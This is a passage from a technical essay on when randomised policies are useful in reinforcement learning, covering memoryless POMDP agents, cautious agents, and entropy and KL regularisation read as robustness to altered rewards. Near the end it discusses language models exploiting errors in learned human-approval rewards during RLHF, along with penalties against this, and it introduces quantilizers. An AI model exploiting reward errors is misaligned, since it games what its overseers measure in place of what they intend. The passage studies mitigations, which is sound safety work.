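Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simple driving simulator. When the expert drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times a second, an earlier algorithm that imitates the expert had the same collision rate, while theirs drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Their method drove at medium speed without collisions when the expert aimed for other cars and left the road, and did the same with no expert. Much of this improvement comes from assuming that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. If the designer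 is unsure and includes both each feature and its negative, the value of the game falls to zero and the apprentice just imitates the expert.

They add that anyone who wants a policy without the initial draw can have one, since at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee. This is true but of limited use, because the agent does not know which policy that is. In the two-action example, A meets the guarantee of 3.33 in scenario 1 and B meets it in scenario 2.

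### Between the average and the worst case

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) combines a prior with some pessimism. The agent trains many neural networks to predict rewards. Their predictions match in familiar situations and tend to differ in new ones, so the networks serve as a sample of plausible reward functions. The agent then repeatedly draws $N$ of these at random and tries to do well on average over the $k$ that are worst for its policy. With $k = N$ it maximises expected return, and with $k = 1$ it approaches maximin as $N$ grows.

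Even slight pessimism can make randomising optimal again. In the two-action example at even odds, the agent plays A when $k = N = 1$. When $k = 1$ and $N = 2$, the two samples differ half the time, and the agent then counts only the worse scenario. Always playing A now scores 2.5 and always playing B scores 1.25, but playing A with probability 1/3 scores 3.33, the best possible. A prior therefore removes the need to randomise only if the agent maximises expected return under it.

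In the main experiment, the agent learned to label handwritten digits for a reward of 1 per correct answer. It could also ask for help, for a sure reward of 0.25. It was then shown pictures of clothing, for which it had never received any reward. When a separate policy was computed for each picture, the most cautious setting ($k=1$, $N=20$) asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures, while an agent that acted on a single network's predictions did so on about 2%. On familiar digits, the cautious agent asked less than 2% of the time. When one policy had to cover all the clothing pictures together, the agent was less cautious and asked for help on at most 29% of them. Caution also depended on having enough data. Networks trained on only 1% of the digits had not learned that asking for help reliably gives a reward, and making the agent more pessimistic did not make it more cautious.

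In a driving task, the agent was trained with obstacles only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious versions drove more slowly and hit fewer of them.

These results support pessimism about unfamiliar rewards more than they support randomising. Asking for help corresponds to action C. If exactly one of the ten labels is correct and the agent has no idea which, choosing a label at random guarantees an expected reward of 0.1, while asking for help guarantees 0.25. A maximin agent would therefore ask every time. It would guess at random only if the reward for asking were below 0.1.

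The method assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities. Mohammedalamen and colleagues warn that if these are uncertain too, a sound algorithm seems to need policies that depend on the entire history.

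## An agent without memory in an environment it cannot identify

An agent may need to randomise if it cannot tell which state it is in and cannot remember what it has done. This is true even when it faces no adversary, assigns a probability to everything it does not know, and maximises expected return.

The standard model of hidden states is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations to an MDP, with a probability $\beta(o \mid s)$ that state $s$ produces observation $o$. The agent sees only the observation. A memoryless policy therefore gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$, which is the same for any two states that produce the same observation. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed including randomised policies in the search for good memoryless policies.

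### Two states that look the same

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives a small example. States 1a and 1b look identical to the agent, but the right action is B in 1a and A in 1b. The right action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action gives $-R$ and leaves it in place. The agent does not see its rewards until later.

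"Always A" gets stuck. From 1b it earns $R$ once, moves to 1a, and then loses $R$ at every step. "Always B" gets stuck in 1b in the same way. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step is right half the time in either state, so it averages zero. In general, if the agent plays A with probability $x$, it spends a fraction $x$ of its time in 1a, and its average reward is

$$x \cdot R(1-2x) + (1-x) \cdot R(2x-1) = -R(1-2x)^2.$$

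The fair coin is the best memoryless policy, and the two deterministic ones are the worst.

Alternating between A and B is better still. Action A always ends in 1a and action B always ends in 1b, so an agent that remembers its last action knows where it is and should now take the other action. If its first action is wrong, it stays where it is and the next action is right. It therefore earns $R$ at every step after the first, wherever it starts.

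With $R = 1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either state, the expected returns are:

| Policy | Expected return |
| --- | --- |
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 9 |

### Why the averaging argument fails

In a fully observed MDP, the agent can choose the better action in each state separately, but here it has to make one choice for both states. Under the fair coin, the expected future reward is zero from either state, so A is worth $-R$ in 1a and $R$ in 1b. The agent is equally likely to be in either state, so playing A once instead of tossing the coin doesn't change the expected return. Playing A at every visit loses $R$ per step, because it changes how often the agent is in each state.

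The same failure appears in the state-action frequencies. In the long run, "always A" puts all its weight on A in 1a, and "always B" puts all its weight on B in 1b. The fair coin puts a quarter on each of the four state-action combinations, and no average of the two deterministic policies gives these frequencies. An agent that tosses one coin at the start to choose between "always A" and "always B" still loses $R$ a step in the long run. To avoid this, it has to draw again at every visit, whereas in a fully observed MDP a single draw at the start can always give the same expected return as repeated draws.

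Müller and Montúfar (2021) show in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities. If only the probabilities for one observation vary, the degree of these polynomials is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. When the observation identifies the state, the degree is at most one, so the return cannot peak in the middle of a line between two such policies. When two states produce the same observation, the degree can be two, and the return can peak in the middle, as $-R(1-2x)^2$ does.

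Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's absent-minded driver has the same difficulty. He wants to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look identical and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he expects

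$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 1.33. A driver who could remember passing one exit would earn 4.

The product $p^2$ appears because the driver continues with the same probability $p$ at both exits. Under the best plan, as in the two-state example, he has no reason to prefer either action on any single occasion. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so 60% of his decisions occur at the first. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, a weighted average of 1.6. Exiting is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6.

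The agent would not need to randomise if its policy could use a different probability at each time step. Each probability would then govern at most one choice in any run, so the expected return would be linear in each probability with the others held fixed. The agent could therefore move the probabilities one by one to 0 or 1 without lowering the expected return. This works for any fixed number of steps, even if the agent remembers nothing but the time.

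Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, measure how much an agent can gain by using a clock to switch between rules. In one of their examples, the best deterministic memoryless policy earns 4.022, while an agent that tracks the state perfectly earns 10. Deterministic policies that repeat a cycle of three rules earn up to 7.479, and those with a cycle of nine earn up to 9.607. A longer cycle is not always better. A cycle of ten earns at most 8.810 because it cannot reproduce the cycle of nine.

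### How much randomness is enough

Montúfar, Rauh and Ay show in *Uncertainty and Stochasticity of Optimal Policies* that if $k$ states can produce a given observation, some optimal memoryless policy mixes at most $k$ actions in response to it. A robot with fifty actions therefore needs to mix at most two of them when two states look alike, and it can act deterministically when the observation identifies the state. The bound cannot be lowered in general, because in some problems every optimal memoryless policy mixes at least $k$ actions.

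The mixture may include actions that the agent would not choose if it knew the state. Montúfar and colleagues note that the agent may prefer a more conservative action if the others could be disastrous in the wrong state. In the two-state example, suppose a third action C gives a reward of $R/2$ in either state and leaves the agent in place. C is not the best action in 1a or in 1b, but always playing C is now the best memoryless policy, so the agent no longer needs to randomise.

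Hidden states do not always make randomising useful either. Montúfar and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy maximises the long-run average reward if the agent's observations give it no information and every action, repeated forever, would lead to the same long-run distribution over states. The agent's choices then have no effect on how often it visits each state, so its average reward is linear in its action probabilities. Armstrong's example violates the second condition, because repeating A leads to 1a and repeating B leads to 1b.

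### The coin as a substitute for memory

An agent that remembers everything can always do without the coin. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the standard reduction. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state in light of all its past actions and observations, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. The belief then serves as the state of a new, fully observed MDP, with the Bellman equation

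$$V^*(b) = \max_a \left[\sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V^*(b_{a,o})\right],$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest value at each belief, so it can be deterministic. A memoryless agent randomises only because it lacks the information that would tell it which action to take now. The coin is a poor replacement when memory is available: it earned 0 where alternating earned 9.

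Müller and Montúfar point out, however, that finding the best policy with unlimited memory is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, which in practice makes it intractable for large problems. Over an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, say memory-based methods are notorious for the amount of computation they need, and study randomised memoryless policies as an alternative. These are also hard to optimise. *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits Michael Littman with a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

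Randomising may still help an agent that has a little memory. An agent that can store a few notes is equivalent to a memoryless agent that sees those notes as part of each observation. If the notes do not distinguish two states that call for different actions, the agent is in the same position as the driver.

### A casino with unknown odds

The same reasoning applies to an agent that sees its state perfectly but does not know which MDP it is in. The MDP's identity acts as a hidden part of the state that never changes, so a prior over MDPs turns the problem into a POMDP.

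Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, illustrate this with a casino. Each turn in the casino costs 1, and the player either leaves for good or plays. A win pays 10 on the next step and ends the game, while a loss leaves the player in the casino. With equal chances, the casino is one where the player always wins or one where the player always loses. The discount factor is 0.99. If the player plays with probability $x$ at each turn, the expected return is

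$$V(x) = \tfrac12\left(-1 + 9.9x - \frac{1}{1-0.99x}\right).$$

Always playing is worth −45.55, because the player pays forever in the losing casino. Never playing is worth −1, the cost of the first turn (Valdettaro and Faisal print this value as 1, but their formula gives −1). The best memoryless policy plays with probability 0.69 and earns about 1.34 on average. It earns 5.84 in the winning casino and loses 3.16 in the losing one, where the player eventually leaves by chance.

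A player who can remember one loss does better without randomising. Playing once and leaving after a loss earns 8.9 in the winning casino and −1.99 in the losing one, an average of 3.46. The memoryless player cannot follow this rule because it is in the same visible state before and after a loss. Leaving at random limits its losses, but it sometimes leaves the winning casino without playing.

Averaging the candidates works for unknown rewards that the agent learns nothing about, but it would be a serious mistake here. In the average casino, each turn has an independent 50% chance of a win, and always playing would earn 7.82. In the real problem, the same policy earns −45.55 because one loss makes further losses certain.

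### Generalising from limited training

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, apply this idea to agents that train on some situations and then face new ones. Training data $D$ leaves a posterior distribution $P(M \mid D)$ over the MDPs that could be the true one. They define an "epistemic POMDP", in which each episode begins with a draw of an MDP $M$ from this posterior. The agent then acts in $M$ until the episode ends, seeing the ordinary state but not which $M$ it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time:

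$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

The best policy for new situations is therefore the best policy for a POMDP, even though the environment is fully observed. In general, this policy uses memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to randomise.

Their main example is an agent that must name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess costs 1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture until it is right. Suppose it gives one label a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With memory, it tries the likelier label and then the other, and expects 0.1 wrong guesses. A memoryless agent that guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ expects

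$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{1-\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

wrong guesses, since the number of failures before a success of probability $\pi(y)$ averages $(1-\pi(y))/\pi(y)$. The minimum has $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. Here that means guessing the likelier label three times in four, with an expected 0.6 wrong guesses. A fair coin expects 1, and so does an agent that guesses each label with exactly the probability it assigns to it. A deterministic memoryless agent repeats the likelier label, and one time in ten it never stops being wrong. If the agent had only one guess, the expected cost would be linear in $\pi$ and naming the likelier label would be best.

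Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 such pictures. On new pictures, it gave the same answer at every step even when that answer was wrong. Two simple variants performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least probable.

They also show that the optimal policies for the individual MDPs can work poorly for an uncertain agent. For example, a robot might have to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time. Following the zoo's map worked perfectly in every training zoo, but the robot may misread a new map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is better, although that was never the best strategy in training.

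In another of their examples, a policy that is optimal in nearly all the candidate MDPs does worse than a uniformly random one. Suppose switching gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −199 otherwise, while staying gives 0. If the reward for switching stays fixed throughout the episode, always switching averages −1 a step and choosing by a fair coin flip averages −0.5. The example only weakly supports randomising, because always staying averages 0.

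### Randomising in the right place

A memoryless agent also has to randomise in the right states. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level. The goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost leaf, with equal probability, and reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. From any other leaf, the agent returns to the root. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right with equal probability at the root, then always goes left in the left half of the tree and right in the right half.

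Suppose the tree has 50 levels of choices and each full descent multiplies later rewards by 0.9. The expected returns are then:

| Policy | Expected return |
| --- | --- |
| Always go left | 0.45 |
| Toss a fair coin at the top only | 0.82 |
| Toss a fair coin at the top, then turn the wrong way 10% of the time | 0.03 |
| Go left all the way, then right all the way if that fails | 0.86 |

The third policy takes a wrong turn on almost every descent. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can therefore be far worse than adding none, and the damage grows with the depth of the tree. A useful method must randomise in the states where the agent's uncertainty matters and act consistently elsewhere. The last policy again shows that an agent with memory does not need to randomise.

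To approximate this in practice, Ghosh and colleagues train four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalise each policy for departing from a combined one. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. They tested the method, LEEP, on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, PPO ended up worse than the random policy it started from, while LEEP did not.

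These results support taking uncertainty into account, but they do not isolate the value of randomising, because the PPO agent also received a bonus for spreading its probability over several actions. In the maze game, four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so part of the gain came from training several policies and part from linking them.

Valdettaro and Faisal later optimised the same objective more directly for small MDPs, by repeatedly drawing MDPs from the posterior and adjusting the probabilities of a memoryless policy to raise its average return. On random MDPs with five states and five actions, their method did better than planning with a single estimated model when data were scarce. Planning with the average model caught up as data accumulated, and could be slightly better when little uncertainty remained.

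They also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, using 752 states and 25 treatments. It raised the estimated chance of survival by about 2.1% on average across states, and by 17.8% in the most favourable state, compared with a policy that took the recorded frequencies as exact. These estimates come from the model, not from treating patients. Valdettaro and Faisal found that both the policy and its estimated value were sensitive to the choice of prior.

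They consider only policies that do not adapt, because experimenting on patients is undesirable. This is a practical reason to do without memory, but the drawback is the same as in the casino. If a treatment fails and the patient's recorded state is the same as before, a policy that depends only on the current state cannot take the failure into account.

### When the reward so far matters

Memory can also matter when the agent sees the state and knows the MDP, if its utility is nonlinear in its total reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. Someone who has 1,000 euros from an earlier step may gamble, while someone who has nothing may take the sure payment. The state is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the state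 must choose the gamble with the same probability in each.

Adding the reward so far to the state fixes this. Theiteration is then over an ordinary MDP in which the agent receives the utility of its total reward at the end, and a deterministic policy is again optimal. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some problems the best policy without this record falls short by 0.5 in expected utility. Since their policies may use a different rule at each time step, the argument about clocks implies that randomising would not help to close the gap.

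Without a clock, it can help. Suppose an agent needs at least 4 euros to pay a debt, and has two turns in the same state. A safe action pays 1 and a risky one pays 3 or nothing with equal chances. Two safe actions never raise enough, and two risky ones succeed only if both pay, which happens a quarter of the time. An agent that takes the risky action with probability $x$ on each turn succeeds with probability

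$$\tfrac14 x^2 + x(1-x) = x - \tfrac34 x^2,$$

which is the driver's formula divided by 4. The best $x$ is again 2/3, and the chance of success is one third. An agent that can count its money takes the risky action first, plays safe if it wins, and pays the debt half the time.

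## Entropy bonuses as protection against a changed reward

Many reinforcement learning programs receive a bonus for acting randomly, as the PPO agents in the maze game did. The bonus is mainly there to encourage exploration, because a program that settles on one course of action too early may never find a better one. An agent that maximises its reward plus such a bonus also maximises its worst-case expected return over a certain set of altered rewards. How useful this is depends on whether those alterations resemble the mistakes designers make.

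### The exponential policy

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

with natural logarithms. It is 0 if one action is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin, and at most $\log n$ for $n$ actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the reward at every step, where $\alpha > 0$ is the weight of the bonus.

Take a single decision in which action $a$ is worth $Q(a)$. The agent maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi)$. Consider the policy

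$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \exp(Q(b)/\alpha).$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a) + \alpha\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

$$\alpha\log Z \;-\; \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}.$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and its score is $\alpha\log Z$.

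With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$, the agent chooses the worse action with probability 0.27. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it does so about once in 22,000 decisions.

### The bonus as a worst case

Now let an adversary add $D(a)$ to the reward of each action, subject to the limit $\sum_a \exp(-D(a)/\alpha) \le 1$. The entropy bonus is exactly the least that these changes can be worth to the agent:

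$$\alpha H(\pi) = \min_D \sum_a \pi(a)D(a).$$

To see why, write $q(a) = \exp(-D(a)/\alpha)$, so that the numbers $q(a)$ add up to at most 1. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)D(a) = -\alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log q(a) = \alpha H(\pi) + \alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $q = \pi$. The adversary's best choice is therefore $D(a) = -\alpha\log\pi(a)$, which adds least to the actions the agent takes most often.

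In the example, the adversary adds 0.31 to the better action and 1.31 to the worse one, so both now give a reward of 1.31, which is the agent's guarantee over the whole set. An agent that always chooses the better action has a guarantee of only 1, because the adversary can add almost nothing to that action if it adds enough to the other.

The guarantee of 1.31 is higher than the original reward for either action, which is at most 1. This happens because each term in the limit must be at most 1, so $D(a)$ can never be negative. The set contains only increases and leaves out the original reward, under which the agent gets 0.73. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes this its main objection to earlier accounts of the duality. A designer who worries that the reward is wrong usually worries that some action is worth less than it seems.

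The set shrinks as $\alpha$ grows, so a larger bonus protects against fewer altered rewards. For example, if both rewards rise equally, they must rise by at least 0.69 to be in the set when $\alpha = 1$, and by at least 1.39 when $\alpha = 2$. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) call this "somewhat surprising" in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

Brekelmans and colleagues remove both problems by measuring randomness against a reference policy $\pi_0$. The agent pays a penalty of $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$, and the adversary's limit becomes

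$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\exp(-D(a)/\alpha) \le 1.$$

If $\pi_0$ is uniform over $n$ actions, the penalty equals $\alpha\log n$ minus the entropy bonus. The optimal policy is the same as before, but every guarantee falls by $\alpha\log n$. The set now includes the original reward ($D = 0$) and grows with $\alpha$. For rewards of 1 and 0 and $\alpha = 1$:

| Policy | Original reward | Guarantee, increases only | Guarantee, uniform reference |
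| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the better action | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Better action with probability 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.5 |

In the new worst case for the 0.73 policy, the reward for the better action falls from 1 to 0.62 and the reward for the worse one rises from 0 to 0.62. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same pattern in a small grid where the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

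This set still favours the agent. Because the exponential function is convex, the limit implies that the average of $D$ under $\pi_0$ is at least zero, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising others. Suppose the better action's true reward is 0.5 and the other's is still 0, an isolated mistake that lies outside the set. The 0.73 policy then gets an expected reward of 0.37, well below its guarantee of 0.62, while always choosing the better action gets 0.5.

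### Decisions in many states

In an MDP, the agent also counts the bonuses it will collect later. The value of a state becomes $V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(s,a)$ depends on $V$ as in an ordinary MDP. The policy in each state is again proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$.

This can change which route the agent prefers. Suppose one route pays 1 and ends, while another pays 0.5 and leads to a choice between two actions that both pay 0 and end the process. With $\alpha = 1$ and almost no discounting, that choice adds a bonus of 0.69. The second route is then worth 1.19, and the agent takes it 55% of the time. The bonus also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Listing the worse action of the original example twice under different names raises its total probability from 0.27 to 0.42. A reference policy that divides its old probability for that action between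 the two copies prevents this.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that, when rewards are finite, the entropy objective of any policy that gives every action a positive probability equals its worst-case return over a set of altered rewards. To measure an altered reward, they take the logarithm of the sum in the adversary's limit at each state the policy visits and add up the results. The expected total must be at most a budget $\epsilon$. The adversary may therefore make large changes in some states and small ones in others, and the set of rewards available to it depends on the policy. Their theorem refers to a positive budget, but the equality is exact only when $\epsilon$ is zero, because raising $\epsilon$ by 1 lets the adversary lower the return by 1.

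The result for altered transition probabilities is weaker. It requires positive rewards, and the agent must train on a pessimistic reward: the logarithm of the original reward, divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state. The agent then maximises a lower bound on its worst-case return, and this bound may be far below the true worst-case return. Computing the pessimistic reward also requires knowing the transition probabilities, unless the transitions are equally noisy everywhere. With a finite number of actions, the adversary's budget is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a larger $\alpha$ protects against larger changes.

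The link to worst-case rewards extends well beyond entropy. In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove that maximising any concave function of the state-action frequencies that meets a mild continuity condition is equivalent to a game in which an adversary picks a new reward and is penalised for departing from the original. The resulting policy is also optimal for the adversary's reward. For entropy, however, this optimality is not informative, because the adversary's reward has the form $V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, which makes all actions in a state equally good and therefore every policy optimal. The entropy policy differs from the others only in having the highest guarantee over the whole set of rewards.

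### Experiments with robots and bandits

Eysenbach and Levine tested the idea mostly on simulated robots, and mostly by changing the environment rather than the reward. In one task, where an arm pushes a puck to a goal, they used the same code to train one agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ and another with $\alpha = 0.00001$. They then put a barrier of three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the usual path and ran 100 episodes. The agent with almost no bonus nearly always hit the barrier. The agent with the larger bonus had learned many routes, some of which went around the barrier. When they instead knocked the puck aside after 20 steps, only the agent with the largest bonus coped with big displacements.

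In another task, a robot inserts a peg into a hole, and a search program looks for the worst place to move the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither succeeded at larger ones. On a benchmark that changes the masses of the robot's parts, training with a large entropy bonus did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness, over five training runs.

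In a navigation task, as in the binary tree, the amount of randomness had to vary by state. The maximum-entropy agent moved precisely near costly regions and more randomly later on, and it often got around a new obstacle. An ordinary agent with the same amount of noise added to its actions everywhere also got past the obstacle, but the noise drove it into the costly regions.

Eysenbach and Levine's direct test of altered rewards is less convincing. On four standard control tasks, only the maximum-entropy agent did well under the worst-case reward, $r(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. But the expected value of this reward is the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what the maximum-entropy agent was trained to maximise, apart from the weight on the entropy bonus.

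These results do not hold for every task. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that the bonus can steer training away from good solutions in control problems that require precise actions, where algorithms without it succeed. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a bonus for spreading visits over many states instead of many actions. This bonus is also equivalent to a worst-case reward problem, but with a different set of altered rewards. It is meant to protect against changes confined to one area, such as a blocked corridor. Its benefits can be more sensitive to the number of trial runs than those of the action bonus.

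### Choosing the set first

In all these results, the form of the bonus determines the set of altered rewards, even if nobody has examined what could be wrong with the reward. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) answer this objection in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* by starting from an uncertainty set and deriving the penalty that protects against it. Uncertain rewards lead to a penalty on the policy, and uncertain transitions add a penalty that also involves the values of states. The longer version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), presents this as a way to obtain robust policies with less computation, because the agent no longer has to solve a separate worst-case problem.

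A small calculation shows how much the choice of set matters. Suppose evidence suggests that the two rewards, estimated at 1 and 0, may be wrong by any amounts whose squares add up to at most $\rho^2$. The worst case for a policy that chooses the better action with probability $x$ is

$$x - \rho\sqrt{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

For $\rho \le 1$ this is highest at $x = 1$, so the agent should not randomise. For $\rho = 2$ the best $x$ is 0.69. With an entropy bonus the agent randomises for every positive $\alpha$, but with this set it randomises only if the possible error is larger than the gap between the two estimates.

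The method is simple if the adversary can change the reward in each state independently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) deals with a reward that is only known to correlate with the true one. This correlation requirement links the possible errors across states, so the worst case no longer reduces to a simple penalty, and the agent has to solve or approximate the worst-case problem directly.

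Eysenbach and Levine show that any maximin policy is also a maximum-entropy policy for some reward. In the earlier example with two scenarios, the maximin agent played A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Setting the rewards for A and B to $\log(1/3)$ and $\log(2/3)$, with $\alpha = 1$, reproduces this policy. Constructing the reward this way requires already knowing the maximin policy, so Eysenbach and Levine also search for a reward whose robust set covers all the candidate rewards. On ten random problems with five actions and five candidate rewards, this method achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average. Choosing the action with the highest minimum reward across the candidates achieved 56%, and choosing uniformly at random achieved 60%. A linear program solves problems of this size exactly, so the result matters mainly for problems that are too large for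 one.

### Fitting the weight to data

Another response is to keep the entropy bonus but choose $\alpha$ using evidence about errors in the reward. Many programs already adjust $\alpha$ automatically, but they do so to reach a target entropy, which is also set without information about those errors.

Suppose instead that records show a second type of user, for whom the rewards are 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 0. With a uniform reference, this change lies in the protected set if

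$$\tfrac12\left(e^{1/\alpha} + e^{-2/\alpha}\right) \le 1,$$

which requires $\alpha \ge 2.08$. At that value, the agent chooses the first action with probability 0.62, and it earns 0.62 from the first type of user and 0.76 from the second. Always choosing the first action would earn nothing from the second type. But a designer who knows both types can apply maximin to them directly. The agent then plays the first action with probability 2/3 and earns 0.67 from either. The entropy policy gives up some of this guarantee because it also hedges against many changes for which there is no evidence.

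### Actions that should never happen

The exponential formula gives every action some probability. This hardly matters if the agent knows that an action is disastrous. With $\alpha = 1$, an action worth 100 less than the best one has a probability of around $10^{-44}$. The risk is larger when the action seems only moderately worse and the agent runs for a long time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an action that seems worse by 1 has a probability of 0.000045 at each step, but over 10,000 steps the agent has a 36% chance of taking it at least once. If that action is in fact catastrophic, taking it causes harm that a deterministic policy would have avoided. Randomising can also reduce harm, because the action that looks best may be the disastrous one, but an agent that still chooses it 73% of the time avoids only part of the loss.

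One remedy is to replace entropy with a different measure of randomness. Brekelmans and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and a penalty weight of 0.1. The KL penalty with a uniform reference gives the worse action a probability of 4.7%. A related penalty, based on Tsallis entropy, reduces this to exactly zero, which makes the policy deterministic, but the policy still has a guarantee against some altered rewards.

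*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines the entropy bonus with penalties for entering failure states. The most likely course of action then stays away from those states and tolerates noise in the agent's movements, and $\alpha$ controls how cautious it is. An operator could therefore train with the bonus and always execute the most likely action. This avoids the random mistakes but loses the reward guarantee of the randomised policy. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the most likely action is the better one, and the guarantee falls from 0.62 to 0.31.

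A reference policy taken from data offers more. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$, so an action that the reference never takes has probability zero. The reference also changes which errors are harmless. By the same duality, if the rewards change by any $D$, inside the set or not, the agent's guarantee falls by at most

$$\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)\exp(-D(a)/\alpha).$$

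Let $\alpha = 1$, and suppose the agent has overestimated one action by 3 and made no other mistake. If there are two actions and the reference is uniform, the guarantee falls by up to 2.36. If the reference takes the overestimated action only once in a thousand decisions, the guarantee falls by at most 0.02. With the same reference, an overestimate of 100 can still lower the guarantee by 93.

Developers use such a penalty when they train language models on human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model maximises a learned estimate of human approval minus a KL penalty, and that the reference is often a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in the estimate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that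 the penalty works "decently well", but that penalising steep gradients during training instead does significantly better when the learned estimate is poor.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the penalty only keeps the program close to the reference, while the program still maximises the same faulty estimate. It recommends correcting the estimate instead. The bound above partly answers this objection because it limits the damage from overestimating rare actions, but it gives much less protection if the reference often takes the overestimated action. The bound also assumes that the reference behaviour is acceptable, which has to be established separately from the data.

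## Quantilizers: sampling from trusted behaviour when costs are unknown

A quantilizer caps the probability of each action relative to a reference policy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016) for designers who trust some existing pattern of behaviour more than their own utility function. A KL penalty keeps an agent near a reference policy on average but has no such cap, so if an action looks good enough, the agent takes it almost every time, however rarely the reference policy does.

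### The rule and its bound

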